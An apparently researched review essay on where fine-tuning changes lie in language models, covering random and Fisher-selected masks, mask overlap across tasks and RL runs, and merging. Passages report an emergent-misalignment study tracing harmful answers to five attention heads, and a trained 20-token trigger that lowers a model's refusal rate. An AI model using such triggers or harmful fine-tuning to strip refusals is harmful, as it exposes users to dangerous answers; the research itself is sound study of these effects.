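The assumption about thinly spread directions also looks doubtful. It implies that no weight's diagonal Fisher value can be more than about $\mu^2$ times the average. Zhang and colleagues measured these values in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, averaged over individual tokens. The average was 22.19 millionths for all weights and 4.48 millionths for the lowest 99.95%. The remaining 0.05% must therefore hold about 80% of the total, and their values must average about 1,600 times the overall average. This would require $\mu$ to be at least about 40.

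Random masks could still work in such a model. The top 0.05% of its weights amount to about 850,000, so a random 1% mask would contain roughly 8,500 of them. That may be enough if the task needs only a few dozen directions.

The theory also ties the result to the limits that RL places on each step, but random masks work without those limits. Adewuyi and colleagues themselves report that earlier work on random masking matched full SFT on language-understanding tasks with 0.001% of the weights. Random masks probably work because of a general property of large pre-trained models.

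### Choosing weights by their Fisher value

If a few weights are this much more sensitive than the rest, they should be better ones to train. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the diagonal Fisher values that appear in their bound on gradients. They estimated the values once, before training, then trained only the highest-ranked weights with RL for 1,000 updates and compared the results with those for two random masks of each size. Full training raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 22.65% to 56.41%. The other scores, averaged over four training runs, were:

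| Density | Fisher mask | Random masks | Share of gain, Fisher | Share of gain, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 49.7 | 23.2 | 80.0% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 51.4 | 23.9 | 85.2% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 54.0 | 26.4 | 92.9% | 11% |
| 1% | 55.0 | 31.1 | 95.9% | 25% |
| 5% | 56.0 | 47.6 | 98.8% | 74% |

(The last column is calculated from the average scores.)

At 1% density, random masks matched full training in one study but recovered a quarter of the gain in the other, even though the models were similar in size and the tasks were of the same kind. The second result seems to contradict the multiple ticket hypothesis.

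The learning rate probably explains most of the difference between the two results. Zhang and colleagues used a rate of 0.0000005 for every condition, including the random masks. At the same density, Adewuyi and colleagues used a rate 200 times as high. By the simple rule above, 1,000 updates of a random 1% of the weights move the model about as far as 10 updates of full training. Random masks would probably have failed in Adewuyi and colleagues' study too if it had kept the rate for full training, since they found that sparser masks needed higher rates to perform as well.

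Training with the Fisher masks succeeded at the same low learning rate. A small change to a weight with a high Fisher value changes the model's answers a lot, so these weights don't need the larger steps. Based on the same token averages, changing a weight in the top 1% has about 27 times the effect of changing a typical weight outside it by the same amount. The experiment therefore shows that high-Fisher weights learn well at an ordinary learning rate, but it doesn't show that random weights can't learn the task.

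Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with on-policy distillation, where training lasted only 20 small updates and weights that needed to move far were unlikely to do so. The model initially scored 16.25% on a set of 30 competition problems. After training with random masks of 0.5% and 1%, it scored slightly lower, at 15.05% and 15.73%, while the 1% Fisher mask recovered 99% of the gain from full training.

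No one appears to have compared the two kinds of mask with each at its own best learning rate. Fisher masks might also benefit from a tuned learning rate, and they might keep an advantage, particularly below 0.05%, where random masks begin to fail even with tuned rates. Zhang and colleagues write that their subset of weights "need not be unique".

### A found mask in practice

Choosing the weights well also has practical uses. In *Lottery Ticket Adaptation*, Panda, Isik and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned all of a model's weights, selected the 10% with the largest deltas, reset the model to its pre-trained weights, and then trained only the selected weights. The frozen weights keep their pre-trained values, unlike in the lottery ticket experiments on BERT.

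On Mistral-7B, the second round of training matched full fine-tuning. Both won 19.0% of comparisons with GPT-4 on following instructions, and they scored 59.3 and 59.8 on GSM8K. A 1% mask taken directly from the full delta did worse, with a win rate of 13.1%. When Panda and colleagues took the 1% mask from the deltas of the 10% model instead, the win rate rose to 17.4%. Full fine-tuning may be a poor way to identify the few weights that are best to train.

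The mask can also be chosen with much less training. Choosing it with 1% of the data lowered the instruction-following result by 10%, and choosing it at random, with no data, lowered the result by 20%. The random mask was again at a disadvantage, because Panda and colleagues reused the learning rate from full fine-tuning. Under the simple rule, training a tenth of the weights would require ten times that rate.

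The main purpose was to add skills without damaging earlier ones. Fully fine-tuning an instruction-following model on reasoning tasks cut its win rate from 19.0% to 0.2%. When both rounds used masks, and the second mask was chosen from weights outside the first, the win rate fell only to 16.5%, and the reasoning score was slightly higher than with full fine-tuning. Masking also preserved more refusals of harmful requests. After training on 100 harmful examples, the fully fine-tuned model refused 19% of such requests, down from 93%, while the masked version refused 63%.

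With the instruction-following weights off limits, Mistral still reached 59.1 on GSM8K, against 59.8 when it could use any weight. Other weights were evidently enough for the mathematics task. The forgetting experiments have no random-mask comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the protection against forgetting comes from choosing the weights and how much from changing few of them.

### Necessary by construction

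These experiments all test where a model could learn something. In *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, Lin, He and colleagues (2026) instead ask whether a fine-tuned model depends on the subnetwork found in it. They argue that a search after training can't guarantee that it does, because the model may have other routes to the same behaviour. So they train the model in a way that confines the behaviour to one place.

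They begin with an ordinary fine-tuned model and give every row and column of its weight matrices a gate. A weight keeps its delta only if the gates for its row and its column are both open, and otherwise it reverts. Training then adjusts the gates and the deltas together:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\delta}\ \sum_i \sigma(\theta_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{task}}(\theta, \delta) \le \epsilon$$

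Gate $i$ is open when $\theta_i$ is positive, and the sum is a smooth approximation of the number of open gates, much as in diff pruning. The task loss is capped at $\epsilon$. The pressure to close gates grows while the loss is under the cap and eases when the loss goes over it.

Lin and colleagues tried this on four chat models and three behaviours. The masks reverted 59% to 84% of the deltas for refusing harmful requests and 38% to 78% for answering "I don't know" to everything. They reverted only 30% to 55% for writing in Shakespearean English, and even then the models lost much of the style. After 81% of its deltas were reverted, an 8-billion-weight DeepSeek model refused 96.5% of harmful requests, down from 100%.

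Adjusting the deltas along with the gates made a large difference. When they left that model's deltas as they were and trained only the gates, the process stopped at 28% to 34%. The behaviour was therefore not sitting in a compact set of rows and columns waiting for a search to find it. (Whole rows and columns are a coarse unit, so this doesn't exclude a compact set of scattered weights.)

The resulting subnetwork is necessary in a limited sense. Every weight outside it has its pre-trained value, so reverting the subnetwork restores the original model and removes the behaviour. The same is true of the set of all weights that changed in any fine-tuned model. It is also true of each random mask in the multiple ticket experiments, which is necessary to the model trained with it even though the task can be learned with a different mask. A subnetwork can also be necessary as a whole when some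 of its weights don't matter.

Lin and colleagues also trained a trigger of 20 artificial input tokens to switch the behaviour off without editing weights. The trigger pushes the subnetwork's outputs back towards those of the original model. With it, Vicuna-7B's refusal rate fell from 98.0% to 74.5%, close to the original model's 76.5%.

According to the ICML 2026 abstract of *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, these results are direct evidence of causal necessity, and the same triggers fail on ordinary fine-tuned models. The later full text makes a weaker claim, which is better supported. There, necessity holds by construction, and triggers do affect ordinary models, although these end up further from the original than the gated models in all six comparisons. A trigger acts on the whole network and is trained directly to match the original model's answers, so its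 success is little evidence of which weights produced the behaviour. The gated models may also start closer to the original, since fewer of their weights differ from it.

### Five attention heads

In an October 2026 experiment, Haseeb and Tahir tested necessity in models not trained to be sparse. Their paper, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, studies emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of harmful answer starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They used LoRA to fine-tune three misaligned models from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations.

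They first looked for a direction in each model's internal activations that separates harmful answers from acceptable ones. Then they copied the output of one fine-tuned attention head at a time into the original model and measured how far this moved the model's activations along that direction. They did this for 368 heads in each model and kept the top five.

For the main test, they let each fine-tuned model write answers while replacing the outputs of its five heads with those that the original model would have produced on the same text. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers:

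| Harmful answers | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Five selected heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads replaced (average) | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The selected heads did better than all ten random sets in all three models, and the answers stayed as coherent as before. In the finance and sports models, about three quarters of the harmful answers depended on these heads. The medical model lost only two fifths of its harmful answers, so it must have had other ways of producing them. The test used nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, so the exact fractions are uncertain.

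They also partly tested whether the five heads are sufficient to produce the shift, and found that they account for a good part of it but not all. Copying all five into the original model moved it 22% of the way to the medical model along the harmful direction, and 48% and 52% of the way to the finance and sports models.

However, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the heads' outputs, not their weights. A head's output depends on its weights and on its input from earlier layers, and fine-tuning had changed both. Replacing the output undoes both changes, whereas reverting only the head's weights would leave the altered input in place and might have a much smaller effect. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that the experiment doesn't isolate the weight changes responsible or show that the five heads are the smallest sufficient set.

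### What the finished model relies on

The success of many random masks is evidence about the pre-trained model and the task, but it doesn't show which of the changes made by full training produce the skill. When only 1% of the weights can change, training has to put the skill in those weights, and it takes much larger steps to do so. When all the weights can change, training may put the skill somewhere else.

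Weights that can learn a task when trained alone may not be enough for it when grafted from a fully fine-tuned model. RoBERTa's biases learn well when trained alone but make a poor graft. Similarly, RL can train a random 1% of the weights quite well, but most mathematics models failed completely when DARE kept a random 1% of their deltas at the standard scale. Retraining the weights that changed during RL tests whether they can learn the task again, so it doesn't show whether the values they first learned are enough on their own.

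The missing test would use a single model, fully fine-tuned by RL or SFT, with no further training. It would score the model with only the deltas of a candidate subnetwork kept, and again with only those deltas reverted. The candidate could be, for example, a learned graft or the weights with the highest Fisher values. Scoring many random sets of weights the same way would show what to expect by chance. The random sets should match the candidate in layer, weight magnitude and delta magnitude, because reverting large deltas is likely to do more damage wherever they are.

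A researcher would then leave the candidate subnetwork reverted and search the remaining deltas for another that restores the skill. If the search succeeds, the fine-tuned model contains at least two such subnetworks, and repeating the process would give a rough count. The search would need the same shuffled-delta control as a search for grafts.

Some of this has been done. The CLIP experiments by Liao and colleagues come closest. They tested both keeping and reverting selected weight changes, and used random sets as a control for the keeping. They also found that the attention and MLP changes corrected many of the same mistakes. For RL, Verma describes a mask of the weights that moved most as the next step towards a causal claim about what training changed, but says the book's experiments did not include it.

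The result could differ between models. If reverting the candidate destroys the skill, reverting matched random sets does little harm, and the search finds no replacement, then the model relies on that particular set. If reverting the candidate does little harm and the search keeps finding replacements, the fine-tuned model contains several subnetworks that can each produce the skill. If the model loses the skill when the candidate is reverted but also lacks it when only the candidate keeps its fine-tuned values, the candidate is part of a larger set of weights that the skill depends on.

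## Whether overlap reflects the task or the pre-trained model

Comparing subnetworks from different tasks and training runs can help show whether the task or the pre-trained model determines which weights they contain. If the task does, two runs on the same task should share more weights than two runs on different tasks. If the pre-trained model does, changing the task should make little difference. Studies of task-specific masks mostly report low overlap, and studies of RL report high overlap. Density explains part of this difference, since the task-specific masks often keep 1% of the weights or less, while the RL subnetworks below contain 13% to 64%.

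### Eight tasks in one model

Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned one RoBERTa model on eight tasks at once, covering inference, sentiment, paraphrase and classification. It was about as accurate as models trained on one task each. They then searched this model for each task's mask separately, starting from an empty mask every time. All eight searches used the same pre-trained weights and the same deltas, so the masks can differ only because of the task's data or randomness in the search.

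The masks had few weights in common. Those for similar tasks, such as SST-2 and CR (both sentiment) or SNLI and MNLI (both inference), shared slightly more. But if these masks were as sparse as the single-task ones, at 0.01%, even a 1% overlap would be a hundred times the overlap expected by chance.

Panigrahi and colleagues also grafted the region for each task and measured how much of the full model's gain on every other task it recovered. Most regions helped only their own task and a few similar ones. The regions for SST-2 and CR helped with each other's task, as did those for SNLI and MNLI. Some transfer went only one way. The region for MRPC helped with QQP, another paraphrase task, but not vice versa. These results are better evidence of task-specific changes than the low overlap is, because they show that different regions have different effects.

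Panigrahi and colleagues also grafted the union of the regions for each of five groups of tasks. The model kept about 70% of the gains on the group's tasks and related ones, but not on other tasks. Adjusting the mask for ten more steps raised this to about 80%. Combining these regions was easier than merging separate models would be, because the deltas all came from one model that had learned the tasks together.

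### Masks for separately trained models

Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression*, started from separate models, one per task. They added up the models' deltas and asked whether a mask could recover each task from the sum. Their method, TALL-masks, chooses for each weight whichever of two values is closer to that task's fine-tuned value: the pre-trained value, or the pre-trained value plus the summed delta. Reverting the weight leaves an error of $|\delta_t|$, and keeping the summed delta leaves an error of $|\delta_{\text{sum}} - \delta_t|$. The mask for task $t$ therefore keeps a weight if

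$$|\delta_t| \ge \lambda_t\,|\delta_{\text{sum}} - \delta_t|$$

With $\lambda_t = 1$ this picks the closer value. Wang and colleagues tuned $\lambda_t$ on validation data, and a smaller value keeps more weights. Here is an example with three tasks and $\lambda_t = 1$:

| | Task 1 delta | Task 2 delta | Task 3 delta | Sum | Masks that keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight A | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.33 | Task 1 |
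| Weight B | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.10 | 0.25 | Tasks 1 and 2 |
| Weight C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | None |

Wang and colleagues call weights like A "selfish", because only one task uses them, and weights like C "catastrophic", because no task does.

The masks recovered nearly all of the accuracy that merging had cost. The image results below are for the smaller of two CLIP models, and the language results are for T5-large:

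| | 8 image tasks | 20 image tasks | 11 language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 92.8 | 91.3 | 78.7 |
| Summed deltas, scaled, no masks | 70.8 | 60.6 | 63.6 |
| Summed deltas with each task's mask | 92.6 | 90.6 | 76.5 |

The recovery is over 99% on both sets of image tasks and 96% on the language tasks, so merging had not erased the task information. However, the masks supply some of that information, because the rule computes each mask from the task's own delta.

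The overlap between these masks is weak evidence of which weights a task needs. With two tasks and $\lambda_t = 1$, the rule assigns each weight to the task with the larger delta, so the masks share only weights whose deltas are equal in size, even if both models learned the same task. Conversely, fine-tuning made exactly the same change to weight C for all three tasks, but the rule marks it as useless to all of them because the summed change is three times as large as each task's own.

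Removing both selfish and catastrophic weights from the merged model raised its average on the 20 image tasks from 60.6 to 65.4. With TIES, a merging method that first drops small deltas and resolves sign disagreements, removing only the catastrophic weights usually worked better. The categories therefore depend partly on how the deltas were merged.

Wang and colleagues also prevented tasks from sharing weights by dividing a model's weights at random into eight equal sets and training a different set for each task. The separate models had an average accuracy of 89.8, against 92.8 with ordinary fine-tuning, so a random eighth of the weights was enough to learn most of each task. Merging these models kept 76.6% of their accuracy, almost the same as the 77.0% kept when merging ordinarily fine-tuned models. The tasks interfered with each other even though they changed none of the same weights,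 because a change to one weight can alter the inputs to others.

### Low overlap that is still above chance

He and colleagues compared masks for twelve language tasks, each keeping 1% of RoBERTa's weights. Most pairs had a Jaccard overlap below 5%, which they describe as minimal, although random masks of that size would overlap by only 0.5%.

However, 0.5% is too low a baseline for these masks. He and colleagues found that the masks contain a disproportionate share of normalization-layer weights, of which RoBERTa-base has only about 38,000. If every mask contained all of these and the rest of its weights were random, the expected Jaccard overlap would be between 2% and 3%, depending on whether the 1% is a share of all the weights or only of those outside the token embeddings. The concentration of the masks in one kind of weight could therefore account for a good part of an overlap below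 5%.

It could not explain the overlap among the four sentiment tasks, which was above 10%. The masked deltas for each pair of these tasks also had a cosine similarity of almost 1, so fine-tuning had moved the shared weights in nearly the same direction. This is the clearest sign in the mask studies that overlap can reflect a shared skill.

He and colleagues argue that smaller overlap also reduces conflict when models are merged. They merged models for QNLI and MNLI using masks of different sizes, and performance fell as the overlap grew. But larger masks also include more changes of every kind, and in the experiment with eight separate sets of weights, interference remained even without overlap.

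### The same task with a different seed

Neither the eight-task experiment nor the comparison of twelve tasks includes the most useful control, a second mask for the same task from a different random seed. Suppose two masks for different tasks have a Jaccard overlap of 4%. If two masks for the same task overlap by 60%, the task strongly affects which weights are selected. If they overlap by only 5%, the search can find many interchangeable sets of weights for one task, and the low overlap between tasks is almost no evidence that different tasks need different weights.

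Related methods have found both low and high overlap between masks trained from different random seeds. *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (2023) describes a search of GPT-2 small for weights whose removal suppresses a chosen set of facts. For the same facts, masks from three seeds shared about 3.7% of their combined weights. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) reports that five seeds produced identical masks for one simple operation on sequences. Those masks selected whole components instead of single weights, so there were far fewer possible masks.

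*When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) had already cast doubt on overlap as a measure of task similarity. The good subnetworks it found by pruning BERT were unstable. Subnetworks for different tasks still shared more attention heads than independent ones would, but the number they shared didn't depend on the type of task. For example, MRPC and QQP, which both test paraphrase, shared fewer heads than MRPC and MNLI.

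The most important weights can change even during a single run. *Parameter Importance is Not Static* (2026) tracked the mask of most important weights during SFT, and by the end of training its Jaccard overlap with the first mask had fallen below 50%. Masks for different tasks also had low overlap, but some of that could come from comparing runs at different stages.

A full control for the twelve-task study would repeat the fine-tuning and the mask search separately, because either could change the result. Repeating the search would take little compute, since it can work with as few as eight examples per class and ten passes through them.

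### RL runs from the same starting model

RL studies do include repeated runs. Mukherjee and colleagues trained the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B twice with DPO, changing only the seed. They also changed the training data, from Tulu's preference pairs to mathematics solutions from the PRIME project. Finally, they compared two models trained from Eurus-2-7B-SFT with different seeds, data and algorithms. The one-sided overlaps, with chance levels in brackets, were:

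| What differed | Share of first subnetwork in second | Share of second subnetwork in first |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 60.5% (36.7%) | 60.6% (36.7%) |
| Data | 26.7% (14.6%) | 67.1% (36.7%) |
| Seed, data and algorithm (DPO, then PRIME) | 59.1% (23.0%) | 33.2% (12.9%) |

Even with the same data and algorithm, about 40% of the weights that changed in one run did not change in the other. Changing the data did not bring the overlap closer to chance. Measured on the smaller subnetwork in each pair, the overlap covered 38% of the distance from chance to complete overlap when only the seed differed, 48% when the data differed, and 47% when everything differed. From these figures, the starting model seems to matter more than the task.

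Zhu and colleagues compared the five RL models, including DeepScaleR and ProRL, that started from the same distilled DeepSeek model. In the thirteenth block, the average Jaccard overlap was 0.58, compared with about 0.43 by chance, and the average for each type of matrix was between 0.55 and 0.60. They describe the five datasets as disjoint, but their table gives the same mixture of subjects for both ProRL models, so the runs are not fully independent.

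### How much overlap weight size would produce

Small weights show changes in bfloat16 most readily, and all runs from one model start with the same small weights, so weight size alone must produce some overlap. In the DeepSeek model, the middle half of the weights range in size from about 0.012 to 0.045, according to *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*.

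A rough calculation gives the overlap that this would cause. Suppose that the weights follow a bell curve, which fits that range well. Suppose also that the deltas follow bell curves, are unrelated to the weights and to each other, and count as a change only if they exceed a fixed percentage of the weight. Two subnetworks with densities $p$ and $q$ should then share the following fraction of all weights:

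$$p + q - 1 + \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\cos\frac{\pi p}{2}\,\cos\frac{\pi q}{2}\right)$$

The last term is the probability that both runs leave a weight unchanged. Nothing in the formula depends on the task. The table gives the share of the smaller subnetwork that also lies in the larger one:

| Pair of runs | Chance | Weight size alone | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, different seeds | 37% | 63% | 61% |
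| DPO, different data | 37% | 83% | 67% |
| DPO and PRIME | 23% | 75% | 59% |
| DeepScaleR and a model distilled from it | 22% | 67% | 68% |
| Two 7B mathematics models | 23% | 73% | 81% |
| DeepScaleR and DeepCoder | 30% | 69% | 81% |

(The first three measurements come from Mukherjee and colleagues, the fourth from Yu, Ma and colleagues, and the last two are calculated from figures in the study of merging by Wu and colleagues.)

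For the five models that Zhu and colleagues compared, the same calculation gives a Jaccard overlap of about 0.55, close to the measured 0.58. Weight size could therefore explain most of the overlap between RL runs, and all of it in some pairs.

The calculation probably exaggerates the effect. It implies that nearly 40% of DeepScaleR's changes should fall in the smallest tenth of its weights, but the measured figure is 29.7%. The fixed tolerance Mukherjee and colleagues used also hides many changes to small weights, especially in runs with small deltas. That may be why the second and third rows fall short of the prediction, so the shortfall isn't clear evidence that the data mattered.

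A baseline matched on weight size would give a better estimate. Alternatively, researchers could save the FP32 weights and compare the largest deltas in each run, so that the comparison doesn't depend on rounding to bfloat16.

### Rotating a layer without changing its function

Zhu and colleagues went beyond comparing finished models and altered the pre-trained weights themselves. Within an attention head, the value matrix produces a vector and the output matrix reads it. If both use the same rotated coordinates, the rotation cancels:

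$$(VR)(W_O R)^{\top} = V R R^{\top} W_O^{\top} = V W_O^{\top}$$

Here $V$ holds the value vectors, $W_O$ is the output matrix, and $R$ is a rotation, so $RR^{\top}$ is the identity matrix. For example, suppose two value weights, 0.20 and 0.01, feed two output weights, 0.50 and 0.30. Their combined effect is 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.103. Rotating both pairs by 45 degrees changes the value weights to 0.148 and −0.134 and the output weights to 0.566 and −0.141. All four weights have changed, but their combined effect is still 0.103.

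Zhu and colleagues applied such a rotation to layers 20 and 25 of Qwen3-4B-Base. In layer 20 they also reordered the attention heads, adjusting all four attention matrices to match so that the layer computed the same function. They then trained the altered model with RL and compared its subnetwork with that of an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance in the two altered layers and stayed high in the others. The subnetworks of two ordinary runs overlapped strongly in all layers.

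This is the most direct evidence that the pre-trained model determines the overlap, because the researchers changed the arrangement of its weights while keeping its initial behaviour the same. The unaltered layers were a control within the same run. If the overlap had come from the data, the reward or the training software alone, it should have survived in the altered layers too.

The experiment doesn't show which property of the weights causes the overlap. Zhu and colleagues attribute it to the model's geometry, meaning that some directions of change disturb the network less than others. But rotation also changes the sizes of individual weights, so it would remove the overlap even if weight size were the only cause. In the example, the weight that was 0.01 becomes −0.134 and has to move 16 times as far before its bfloat16 value changes.

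A drop in overlap after rotating a head's weights does not rule out a role for the task. If the task requires a change in what a head computes, that change will fall on different weights after a rotation. Reordering the heads is even less informative because it moves each weight to a new position. Unless the researchers undid the reordering before comparing, the measured overlap would fall even if training changed exactly the same weights. The argument that overlap does not reflect the task therefore depends on the overlap between runs with different data, which weight size could also explain.

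### What merging adds about direction

Two runs that change the same weight may move it in opposite directions. Wu and colleagues counted these conflicts when they merged RL models. Training changed the same 11.53% of all weights in their first two 7B mathematics models, compared with about 3.3% expected by chance. It moved 49% of these shared weights (5.60% of all weights) in opposite directions, close to the 50% expected if the directions were random. The two models' weight changes were also nearly orthogonal in every layer, with cosine similarities close to zero.

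The two models therefore overlap in which weights changed but not in how those weights changed, although both learned mathematics from the same starting model. Weight size would produce this pattern, but a shared skill stored in the same way would not. The sentiment grafts are a much better candidate for shared skill because their shared weights moved the same way.

DeepScaleR was trained on mathematics and DeepCoder on programming, yet 18.45% of the weights changed in both models, and only a tenth of those moved in opposite directions. Weight size can't explain this agreement. Similar changes may help with both tasks, or the models may share some training. The same group developed both, but the paper lists them as separate runs from the same starting model.

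This pair wasn't easy to merge, even though it had few conflicts. Averaging the two models gave a HumanEval score of 15.2, compared with 36.6 for DeepCoder alone. Wu and colleagues raised the merged score to 30.9 with a method that adds the deltas where their signs agree. Where the signs conflict, it keeps the delta from the model that is more sensitive to that weight, as measured by the diagonal Fisher value. On the first 7B pair, the method scored 86.6 on GSM8K and 70.8 on MATH, about the same as the model from which RL had started.

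Wu and colleagues attribute the failures to near-orthogonal updates. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) reports similar geometry but the opposite result, with RL models merging better than SFT models. Moving an SFT model towards a model for another task clearly damaged its performance, while an RL model's performance stayed stable. The paper concludes that RL updates for different tasks conflict less because they are closer to orthogonal.

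The two studies may differ because Wu and colleagues mostly merged models for the same task. They may also differ because cosine similarity poorly predicts how much merging helps. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which cosine similarity was only weakly related to the benefit of merging. Two deltas can be nearly orthogonal overall and still overlap in the few directions that affect a matrix's output most.

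Yuan and colleagues found that weight changes unique to one of their RL models were important for that model's own task and did little harm to the others. Averaging three models divides each unique change by three, which they call signal dilution, so their method enlarges those changes to compensate. But a change can be unique without being specific to the task. RL changed 46.2% of the weights in their tool-use model and only 3.2% in their programming model, so at least 93% of the weights changed in the tool-use model had to be unchanged in the programming model, whatever the two had learned.

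### Separate subnetworks for continual learning

Low overlap is useful in practice if it lets a model learn new tasks without losing old ones. *Sparse Subspace-to-Expert Sharing for Task-Agnostic Continual Learning* (Siddika, Hossen and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's updates into blocks for single tasks and blocks that several tasks share. A new task may share an existing block only if its update passes tests of both direction and sign, so the method doesn't treat two tasks as compatible just because they change the same weights.

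In *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead look for separate subnetworks before training. They sorted instructions into six categories, such as memory, analysis and creation, and selected the weights with the largest average gradients for each. They report overlaps below 0.002%, but they don't state the density (the fraction of weights selected), so we can't calculate the overlap expected by chance. If they measured one-sided overlap (the share of one subnetwork's weights that are also in another), the chance level equals the density. At any density above 0.002%, the subnetworks would then share fewer weights than random ones.

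It is also unclear what these subnetworks do. The gradients came from asking the model to name an instruction's category, so they show which weights affect that classification. The model may use different weights to carry out the instruction. Jiang and colleagues caution that the separation does not prove functional independence.

Their method trains on each example by updating only the weights in the subnetwork for its category. It averaged 38.9 on five tests, compared with 26.0 for random subnetworks and 24.2 for full fine-tuning. Most of the advantage over random subnetworks comes from two tests. On one of them, CMMLU, the method scored 28.9 and random subnetworks scored zero. Guessing would score 25 because each question has four options, so the zero probably means that the model didn't answer in the expected format. The random subnetworks were also trained at the same learning rate as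 the selected ones, which puts random weights at a disadvantage. Sending each example to the wrong category's subnetwork would test whether the categories matter, since the selected weights would still have large gradients.

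## Where in the network the changes lie

Two training runs can change different weights in the same parts of the network. Researchers have looked for such parts by comparing layers and matrix types, comparing the weights within one matrix, and testing which components a model relies on at each point in a sentence.

### Layers and types of matrix

When Radiya-Dixit and Wang fine-tuned BERT, every block changed, but the value and output matrices of attention changed considerably more than the query and key matrices. The query and key matrices determine which positions a token attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what information it takes from them. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have changed that information more than the choice of positions.

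Later blocks moved further than earlier ones when distance is measured by the total size of the deltas, but less when it is measured by angle. Both can be true if the later blocks have larger weights, because a change of a given size turns a longer vector through a smaller angle.

A large change in some part of the network doesn't mean that the task needs it. Radiya-Dixit and Wang also fine-tuned BERT with some parts frozen at their pre-trained values, and tested it on MRPC, the paraphrase task:

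| Frozen part | Weights still trained | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 109 million | 89.4 |
| Key matrices | 102 million | 89.1 |
| Last two blocks | 95 million | 88.8 |
| Word embeddings | 86 million | 89.3 |
| All three | 66 million | 88.7 |

Freezing all three lowered the score by 0.7 points, about as much as it varied from one run to the next. The last blocks had changed a lot in ordinary fine-tuning, yet BERT learned the task almost as well with them frozen.

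Panigrahi and colleagues looked instead at where their grafts lay in RoBERTa. For most tasks the grafted weights were concentrated in the middle blocks, with AG News as an exception. Most of them were value weights, weights in the first feed-forward matrix, or normalization weights. (The grafts couldn't include the token embeddings or the output layer, because Panigrahi and colleagues had frozen both.)

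The first feed-forward matrices hold about a third of the weights that the search could choose from, so even a random graft would contain many weights from these matrices. The value matrices hold about 8%, and the normalization layers hold less than 0.05%. If normalization weights made up 5% of a graft, that would be more than 100 times their share of the weights available to the search.

In RL models, by contrast, normalization weights hardly ever change. Mukherjee and colleagues compared the blocks and matrices of a DPO model and a PRIME model and found similar sparsity everywhere else.

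Rounding could explain this contrast. A normalization weight is a multiplier that starts pre-training at one. In bfloat16, a weight of exactly one has to fall by about 0.002 or rise by about 0.004 before its stored value changes. At a learning rate of 0.000001, that takes at least 2,000 or so steps in the same direction. Panigrahi and colleagues used learning rates between 0.001 and 0.01 and trained with SGD, whose steps grow with the gradient. A normalization weight can easily have a large gradient because it rescales a signal at every position in the text. The missing changes in RL models are therefore weak evidence that these weights are unimportant for RL.

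There is better evidence that the changes are spread evenly over the other matrices. Zhu and colleagues calculated chance overlaps for each matrix in the thirteenth block of five RL models. Those figures imply that RL changed, on average, about 54% of the attention output matrix and 64% of the value matrix, with the other five matrices in between.

BERT learned MRPC well with two blocks frozen. The even spread of changes therefore doesn't imply, as Mukherjee and colleagues infer it does, that reproducing the fine-tuned model requires changes in every layer.

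### Embeddings and the output head

Wu and colleagues report that most RL changes lie in the intermediate layers, which seems to contradict the even spread that Mukherjee and colleagues found. Both groups used a tolerance of 0.00001, so the tolerance can't explain the disagreement. But they examined different models. Wu and colleagues used 7B models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Mukherjee and colleagues' DPO model belongs to the Llama family.

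The two profiles are consistent. "Intermediate" here covers everything between the token embeddings and the output head, and Wu and colleagues also found about the same amount of change at every depth within that range. Their profile is uneven because it includes the embeddings and the head, where RL changed few weights, while Mukherjee and colleagues plotted only the transformer blocks.

Embeddings change little, as one would expect. Each token has its own row in the embedding table, and if the model has a separate output head, that row gets a gradient only when the token appears in the input. Training on mathematics leaves much of a large vocabulary unused.

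In the same study, SFT also left the embeddings and normalization weights almost unchanged, but it changed the output head substantially. Wu and colleagues attribute this to learning from supplied answers. A higher learning rate could also contribute. Every candidate token has some probability, so every row of the head gets some gradient at every token, and larger steps could push many more of the head's weights past a rounding boundary.

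### Principal weights and small weights

Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern turns one direction of input into one direction of output, with a strength called its singular value. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The block of four 0.2s turns the input (1, 1, 0) into (0.4, 0.4, 0), so its singular value is 0.4. The last entry turns (0, 0, 1) into (0, 0, 0.3), so its singular value is 0.3. If we keep only the stronger pattern, the block stays the same and the last entry becomes zero.

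Principal weights are those whose entries are largest after the matrix is reduced to its few strongest patterns. In this example they are the four 0.2s, although the largest weight is 0.3. A small weight can also be principal. In the matrix with rows (0.35, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.35), the strongest pattern contributes 0.20 to every entry, and a weaker pattern cancels most of that in the two 0.05 entries.

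Zhu and colleagues use principal weights as a stand-in for the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, because those directions take too much computation to find for models that write long answers. They cite experiments in which disturbing principal weights badly damaged reasoning. They theorize that an RL step can change the model's answers only slightly, so it should move mainly in directions where the loss is flat and avoid the principal weights.

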